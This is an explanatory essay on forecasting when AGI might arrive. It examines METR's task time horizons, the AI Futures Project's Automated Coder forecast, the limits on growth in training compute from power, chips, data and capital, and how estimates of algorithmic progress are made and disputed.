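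Critics of both versions doubt that ability improves along one smooth scale. AI might have little economic effect for years and then suddenly have a large one. Davidson answers that a sceptic can treat the share of tasks as an arbitrary scale running from today's AI to AGI, and that he knows of no better one. Crox adds that we have no reason to put a jump at any particular point. That is fair, but it is also a reason for wide error bars. A reader raised a more practical objection about money. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, while the company spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Crox accepted that the total bill would be much higher than the cost of the final training runs, and that the scenarios could not show that companies could afford it.

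### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon, measures ability without an end point from biology or a guess about the whole economy. It is unrelated to the horizon length in Cotra's formula. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

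The AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, turns this trend into a forecast in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group extends METR's trend and guesses how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. It calls such an AI an Automated Coder. The model ties the horizon to effective compute, so progress slows if companies run short of money or chips and speeds up as AI helps with the research. The later stages are AI that chooses research directions as well as the best people do, and AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The last stage is closer to AGI, but the group says its modeling of the step from AI research to general ability is very rough.

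Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, got a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder using his preferred inputs. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He put a 10 per cent chance on mid-2027 or earlier and a 10 per cent chance on 2085 or later. The group's previous model, from April 2025, had put full automation of coding three to five years earlier. Most of that change came from a better treatment of how AI speeds up research, and little from new evidence about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, says he doesn't trust the model very much, but trusts no other single method more.

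The choice of horizon matters less than one might think, provided growth stays exponential. Take a starting point of 16 hours, and suppose first that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours, and then that it needs a hundred work-years. The longer horizon takes only 6.6 more doublings. A change in the speed of those doublings matters more. These are the waiting times if the first doubling takes 5.5 months, Lifland's median in December 2025:

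| Horizon needed | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | All take 5.5 months | Each takes 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 100 work-years | 3.5 years | 6.2 years | 12.2 years |

The model's developers expect doublings of the time horizon to get easier. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. Growth must therefore become faster than exponential if AI is ever to reach that point, but it need not do so soon. One researcher who examined the model found that changing this assumption alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Another reader assumed that the horizon would grow exponentially with effective compute, as it arguably had until then, and got 2042. The researcher proposed measuring directly how much AI speeds up people's work. One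 of the developers doubted that this would give much narrower ranges, though the two agreed that it might be the better method by the end of 2026.

The model's use of effective compute is also somewhat circular, because nobody can observe effective compute directly and the model's developers estimate it partly from the time horizon itself. One of them says that the model implies a 10,000-fold increase between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's horizon doubled about six times between the two, so each doubling took roughly 4.7 times as much effective compute. At that rate, extending the horizon from 16 hours to a work-year would take another 50,000-fold increase, and extending it from 16 hours to a hundred work-years would take more than a billionfold increase. If the estimate of effective compute is wrong, the relation between the horizon and computation is wrong too, and nobody could detect the error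 from METR's data.

### Beyond the longest tasks

By 2026 the best systems had reached the longest task lengths METR could reliably measure. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, that is at least 125 times the longest horizon METR can reliably measure. A critic complained that the forecast could not be checked, and one of the forecasters replied that it refers to a hypothetical extended version of the test. He also said he had allowed for the difficulty of creating long tasks, which companies need for both training and testing.

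The measurements below 16 hours have smaller problems. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of some recent models by up to 20 per cent. This is about a third of a doubling, or less than two months of progress. The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time more. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since 2019. A critic of the AI Futures model suspected that the recent pace was temporary. The critic argued that companies had been expanding training by trial and error, paying experts to write training data and letting models think for longer, all from a low base, and that they could not keep multiplying these costs. One of the model's developers answered that his estimated doubling time of 5.5 months was already slower than the recent trend. By April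 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would shorten every wait in the middle column of the table by about a quarter.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that on software tasks where a program can easily check the result, the 50 per cent horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and possibly over 100 times. The writer had expected a factor of about four. At one doubling every 5.5 months, a factor of 20 is about two years of progress. Programmers do many tasks that are easy to check and many that aren't, such as deciding what a program should do. METR's tasks fall somewhere in between, and nobody has shown that they are about as easy to check as the work in an average job.

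These methods give fairly similar dates. The direct approach has a median of 2029, Crox's average is 2030, and Lifland's December estimate for the narrower goal of automated coding is 2032. AI Futures Project also mentions a cruder calculation based on revenue. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all these forecasts extend the same few years of very fast growth in spending and computation. If Crox had kept Davidson's slower growth, even the lower requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP would have been met in 2032 instead of late 2028.

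## How fast the available computation grows

Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent range of four to six, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it grows tenfold every 17 months. A forecaster who extends this growth for another ten or fifteen years assumes that all its causes will continue, but at least two of them can't.

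### The factors

The computation in a training run is a product of four things:

training FLOP = yearly spending on computing × FLOP per dollar × share of the computers given to the run × fraction of a year it lasts

Their growth rates multiply in the same way. By the figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. The length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch gives no yearly figure for how the share of a company's computers in one run changes, but the other numbers imply one. With OpenAI's spending, the first three factors come to 3 × 1.49 × 1.4, or about 6.3, and training compute grew only fivefold:

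| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing (OpenAI) | 3× |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49× |
| Length of the run | 1.4× |
| Share of the computers given to one run (inferred) | 0.8× |
| Training compute | 5× |

The last factor is uncertain because the figures cover different years and companies. If training compute grew sixfold, the share hardly changed. A falling share is plausible, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and that research took more than half in 2024.

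A simpler calculation starts from the cost of the run, which has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying by 1.49, the yearly growth in computation per dollar, gives 5.2, close to the measured rate. Run length and share don't need separate factors, since a run that lasts longer or occupies more machines costs more. Two models from Epoch AI's cost table show the same pattern. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $2 million in 2020, and xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $500 million in 2025. Computation grew 1,600-fold because spending grew 250-fold, while computation per dollar grew only about 6.5-fold.

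Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but they can't get much longer. A company that wants a model by a certain date can start training now, or wait and train for less time with better chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, for a combined improvement of about fourfold a year. In the simplest version of this trade-off, the best length is 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 0.72 years (8.6 months), which matches Epoch's median. A company planning a longer run would do better to start it later. On the current trend, the largest runs reach this length around May 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

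If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, fivefold annual growth falls to about 3.6-fold, and it could fall further. In an Epoch AI breakdown of growth since 2018, the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold, or 2.4-fold combined. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares this with the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which grew 2.3-fold a year. Companies can add chips to a single run much faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's supply.

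### The record run and the research budget

Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest training run with a public compute estimate. No public estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. Josh You notes in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on such models have been limited since early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore describes the years up to 2025 better than the present.

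By then the record was already a poor guide to what companies were spending. OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI using a smaller model and putting more effort into post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times as large as the last, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Yet OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025.

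Most research computation also goes to work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Companies test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that final runs took 9.6 per cent of it. Two smaller Chinese companies published their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. MiniMax may have needed fewer experiments because it could learn from the leading companies, but Z.ai could too, and three companies are too few to show whether this explains the difference.

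An estimate of AGI's cost that counts only one training run leaves out most of the cost of computing. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of total research computing spending to final-run spending, a $10 billion run would belong to a research programme that spends about $100 billion on computing. The gap is smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

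The record run can also make the supply look too small. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it, and estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) on all of them performs

1.7 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

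That is twelve times Grok 4's total, or six times if half the machines keep serving customers. OpenAI could have done a far larger training run than any known, but it evidently considered other uses of the chips more valuable.

### What could stop the growth before 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, which is 10,000 times GPT-4 and 400 times Grok 4. These are the largest runs it thought each limit would allow:

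| Limit | Largest run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread over many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch expected power to run short first. Its estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a cluster of 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But by 2030 chips should do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic should double that, and the run should last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts.

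The largest sites in 2026 are approaching one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while the 2030 run would need almost 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a single site will reach 20 million in early 2029. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, and at that slower pace a site would reach 20 million in early 2030. The 2030 schedule is therefore still plausible, but it leaves little room for delay if the whole run has to happen at one site. Companies can avoid that constraint by training across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. OpenAI had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast that it will reach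 the low double digits in 2027.

Chip supply has grown faster than Epoch's 2024 analysis required. Epoch assumed that one company could get at most about a fifth of the world's output, so a training run on 20 million H100-equivalents would need production of about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. If the stock triples again in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will pass 100 million around the middle of 2027. Epoch correctly predicted shortages of advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists these two as the bottlenecks of 2025, ahead of the processors. Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

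Serving customers and training models both require these chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 per cent in 2026, even though the purchase price of chips keeps falling relative to the work they do. A company that rents its computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, may for a while get much less than the 49 per cent yearly gain.

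Training data is the hardest limit to check. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion, about thirty times as many. A model thirty times as large, trained on thirty times the data, takes 900 times the computation, so text alone would allow about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than 2 × 10^29. Images, video and audio might make up the difference, and models can generate training data themselves, but Epoch could only speculate about how much that would add. This is why the range in the table spans more than three orders of magnitude.

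### Capital

The 2024 analysis left open whether anyone would pay, but so far companies have. The largest cloud companies will make nearly $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though some of that goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance. Epoch expects the total to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. In June 2026 it projected that the companies' capital investments would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. If that happens, they will have to draw on savings or borrow.

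Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave three scenarios for the cost of the hardware in the largest training cluster of 2030: $30 billion if progress disappointed investors, $200 billion if the trend continued and $1 trillion in a boom. A typical one-gigawatt data centre now costs $38 billion, including both hardware and buildings, so the low scenario for 2030 is close to what the largest sites already cost in 2026.

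AI companies can also borrow much more than they earn. In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in yearly revenue and announced $50 billion of investment in data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the project, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. But Broadcom, the chip company that profits from the sale, backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion, and who are repaid last, wanted 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the backed debt. The deal mainly tested Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom can't guarantee debts that grow severalfold every year.

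Revenue has so far justified the lending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the twelve months to August 2026. If that growth stalled, it would hurt both the companies' income and their ability to borrow.

### A national project

A government might spend more than companies would. In July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could do if it pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of its economy as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. That is 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year. Their calculation covers three years of purchases, with 80 per cent of the money going to hardware and each dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing as the year before:

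0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s

Berg and Ho assume that training achieves 40 per cent of this speed and that using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed. A 100-day run would then perform about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales, gives 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their final estimate is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than the ordinary trend would reach it.

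Private companies' investment in 2026 alone is nearly as large as the project's whole three-year budget of $732 billion, so that budget no longer looks extraordinary. OpenAI alone will have about 28 million H100-equivalents if its computing power quadruples in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in 2024 and 2025. A government could still speed things up by putting most of the country's chips into one run, which no company can do while customers are using the chips.

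Power is a bigger problem than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts. Newer chips will narrow the gap, but much of it seems to come from Berg and Ho's assumption of 40 per cent utilisation. A chip that performs 40 per cent of its maximum arithmetic still draws much more than 40 per cent of its maximum power. Building even one gigawatt of capacity takes two years, so a project that started now could not have such a site by the end of 2027 and would have to train across many sites. Berg and Ho also warn that a jump of this size requires trial runs, which take time however much money is available.

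### Another ten years

The growth in spending has a limit that no government can lift. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year for ten years, then in 2035 it will be

$500 million × 3.5^10 ≈ $138 trillion

That cost, for one training run, is more than the world economy produced in 2025. The cost would pass $1 trillion in 2031. Epoch's older estimate of the growth rate, 2.4-fold a year, gives about $3 trillion in 2035. If final runs remained a tenth of research computing, the research behind that run would cost $30 trillion.

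The leading companies can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Starting from 20 per cent, if their computing quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total, and to keep quadrupling they would need world investment to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Some forecasters expect that, but they can't use continued growth in computation as independent evidence that such AI is coming.

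Computation would keep growing after spending levelled off, because companies would go on adding chips to those they already had and the chips would keep improving. But once spending, run length and share all stay flat, growth comes only from the gain in computation per dollar, which is 1.49-fold a year. A tenfold increase then takes nearly six years instead of 17 months.

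## Counting better algorithms as extra computation

Better methods can keep AI improving even when companies can't buy computers any faster. A forecaster who counts them towards effective compute has to put a number on them. The usual way is to choose a level of performance, find the smallest training compute that reached it in each of two years, and divide:

multiplier = FLOP needed in the earlier year ÷ FLOP needed in the later year

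If methods from two years ago need 9 times as much computation as today's to get the same result, methods have improved threefold a year on average. Effective compute counts this improvement as extra computation, so its growth rate is the growth in physical computation multiplied by the improvement in methods. If physical computation grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 50-fold if methods improve tenfold a year.

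### AlexNet's result, seven years later

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet as their fixed point. This was the image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On a standard collection of pictures called ImageNet, it had the right label among its first five guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. They retrained it alongside later designs, noted when each one matched it, and counted the FLOP. A 2019 design called EfficientNet needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet:

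44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7 times less each year

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the computation needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, made hardware 11 times as efficient. Most of the 44-fold reduction came from faster learning. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet, and half as much computation for each pass.

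The multiplier depends partly on how long AlexNet happened to be trained. It trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8 per cent after 62, and if its designers had stopped there, the multiplier would have been 30. The multiplier depends even more on the task. Translation programs improved 61-fold in three years, or nearly fourfold a year.

Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the two kinds of growth. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and methods improved 25-fold by 2018, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They meant that someone who tried to match the models of 2018 by enlarging those of 2012, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that", would have needed 25 times the computation that the 2018 models took.

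### Estimates for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and added a term for the calendar year, so that the formula treats a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more data. They then fitted the formula to the models' scores at predicting text. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval: 5 to 14 months), which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. This estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not improvements in post-training.

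By 2025, predicting text was only part of what AI companies were trying to improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b

where b is the quality of the methods. Models built in the same way share the same b, so comparing small and large members of one family gives k. It came to 0.168 on average. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from computation alone, a company would have to multiply its training compute each year by

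e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. The data for Llama 2 give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while those for Llama 3.1 give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. The full range for the yearly gain runs from a factor of 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest figure, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Its researcher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less computation than any before them. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose is nearly 60-fold. The slopes for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.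 His own estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, has since guessed that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all training, including post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he warns that this guess is rough and might be different on another day.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
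|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Recognising images as well as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 benchmarks, best models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training of language models, a personal guess | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

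A threefold yearly gain compounds to a factor of about 60,000 over ten years, and a tenfold yearly gain to a factor of ten billion. The choice of rate can therefore move a forecast such as Cotra's by a decade or more.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that better methods look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models could reach it with a little more computation. With a hard target, better methods seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

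MIRI's figure is also about catching up, which is often easier than leading. A company that is behind can train its model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the ability of BERT, an earlier model, and took 3 per cent of the computation to train. Because DistilBERT's total leaves out the computation that went into BERT, the measure shows a gain of more than thirtyfold that wouldn't have helped anyone build BERT in the first place.

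Sometimes a later model matches the leader with less computation because the leader was wasteful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores as xAI's Grok 3 about a week later with far less computation, and nobody thinks methods improved that much in a week. For dating AGI, progress at the frontier matters more than how quickly followers catch up, since the first company to build AGI will have none to copy. But nobody can observe the rate of frontier progress directly, because it depends on how well older methods would have worked with more computation than anyone gave them.

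One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the method was unreliable because its slopes ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The reader and the researcher then compared forecasts of how much the cost of matching a particular DeepSeek model would fall after a year. The researcher expected a twentyfold fall and the reader about a thirteenfold one, both well above the older estimate of threefold.

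Much of the measured gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest design and data improved efficiency about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two savings.

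Their rate is low partly because the models were small and the tests easy. They also think that careful data filtering helps small models most, since large ones have enough capacity to accommodate mediocre text. And they argue that the main value of better designs was in making very large training runs possible. Without some of those designs, training on that scale would have become unstable or run out of memory. Comparing the computation needed at a fixed small size doesn't measure this benefit.

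Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year: the 2024 figure from Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a result from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last is based on the price of running models, which fell five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. Training and running costs needn't fall at the same rate, so this result is weak support for an estimate about training.

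### Gains that appear only at scale

Using a single multiplier means assuming that a better method saves the same fraction of the computation at every size. Some methods behave like this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* mentions layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common.

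Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption more broadly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured the effect on the computation needed. Most individual improvements reduced it by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, a type of network common before 2017, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. Adding other studies' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to 76-fold. The threefold yearly rate for language models implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

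Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023, and got

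352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer. The factor of 3.7 comes from Hoffmann's discovery that training data should grow in step with model size, which corrected an earlier rule that gave large models too little data. All the other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6. The first two account for 88 per cent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, and both save more computation at larger sizes.

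The result for 2023 extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. LSTMs might also do better if researchers spent years learning how to scale them up, as they have with Transformers. Ho adds that AI improved in the year before his 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

But if Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the yearly rate depends on the algorithm used for comparison. They imagine a company that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of model each year with a steadily growing budget. The model is a Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word. Measured against an LSTM, the company's efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as size increases. Measured against an ordinary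 Transformer, its efficiency doesn't grow, because its advantage stays at a factor of two.

Effective compute treats physical computation and better methods as separate factors. But if much of the measured progress in methods was a by-product of growth in computation, it will slow when that growth slows. A forecast in which spending levels off in the early 2030s but methods keep improving threefold a year may therefore include gains that only larger budgets could produce. Small developers have already missed most of these gains. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have increased effective compute only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold increase from Moore's law over ten years.

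### When the old method can't do the task

No multiplier exists if the old method could never reach the target, and close to that point it can become enormous. Suppose two programs make fewer mistakes as their computation C grows, measured in some convenient unit, but neither can get below a certain floor:

old method: error = 10% + 40% ÷ √C

new method: error = 5% + 40% ÷ √C

| Target error | Old method needs | New method needs | Multiplier |
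|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 7.1 | 2.25 |
| 12% | 400 | 33 | 12 |
| 10.1% | 160,000 | 62 | 2,600 |
| 8% | impossible | 178 | undefined |

Every row compares the same two methods, and only the target changes. As it does, the multiplier goes from modest to enormous and then becomes undefined.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their measurements probably understated past progress. No earlier program had matched AlexNet, so their 44-fold figure leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. They guessed that enlarging DQN, an early game-playing network, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation. For even cruder methods, they thought the comparison would give "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning".

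The consequences are worse for a forecast of AGI. Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020. If those algorithms could produce AGI with that much computation, a tenfold improvement every year would reduce the requirement to 10^26 FLOP in ten years. But if they would fail at any scale, the requirement in 2020 FLOP is infinite, and dividing it by ten every year changes nothing. Somebody would have to find a method that works, and until then nobody could measure how much computation it needs.

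Forecasters get around this by using a rate from a task they can measure. Epoch AI's direct approach model starts from an estimate for image recognition of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. It then applies a "domain transfer multiplier" to account for the difference between recognising pictures and transforming the economy. Nobody can measure that multiplier before a transformative model exists.

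### Reasoning models as a test

A defender of effective compute can reply that this problem has hardly come up since 2020. New language models have mostly improved at tasks that older models did badly, and larger versions of the older models would have done those tasks better too. Reasoning models are a good test of this reply because they were the biggest change of method in that period.

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, after training it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It was far better at mathematics and science questions than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although the extra training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training computation.

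In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted a curve relating computation to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and extended it to o1's score. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computation. Across several tests and pairs of models, the multiple was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

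The combined scale of Ho and colleagues allows a rough check. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, at its highest setting, scores 2.28. With the average k of 0.168, closing the gap by computation alone would take

e^((2.28 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21 times as much

or between 13 and 70 times with the highest and lowest values of k. OpenAI also tried something close to the real experiment. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, came out in February 2025 and scored 2.09, about three fifths of the way from GPT-4o to o1. Transformer reports that many people found it disappointing, but it did move in the right direction. It probably had better methods than GPT-4o as well, so computation alone may have achieved less than this.

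Reasoning models didn't change the overall trend much either. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in capability from September 2024, just as these models arrived, they only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. This is good evidence for the reply that a forecaster may not need to foresee each new method if enough of them arrive to keep the average steady. But the trend isn't very steady. On the same scale, progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, before o1 came out.

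The average also hides large differences between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including one in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. On a mathematics competition test, ordinary models improved slowly and reasoning models scored far higher. Where the gap is very large, Ho and Berg admit that the equivalent amount of pre-training may be a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for such a run. The multiplier also leaves out the computation needed to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much when it reasoned at length, and about half of its measured gain came from the extra reasoning.

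Most importantly, Ho and Berg made their estimate almost a year after o1 appeared, and an early test might have given the wrong answer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because better data had made them good enough to succeed sometimes by chance. A model that never succeeds earns no reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A researcher who tried it in 2019 might well have measured a multiplier of one and dropped the idea.

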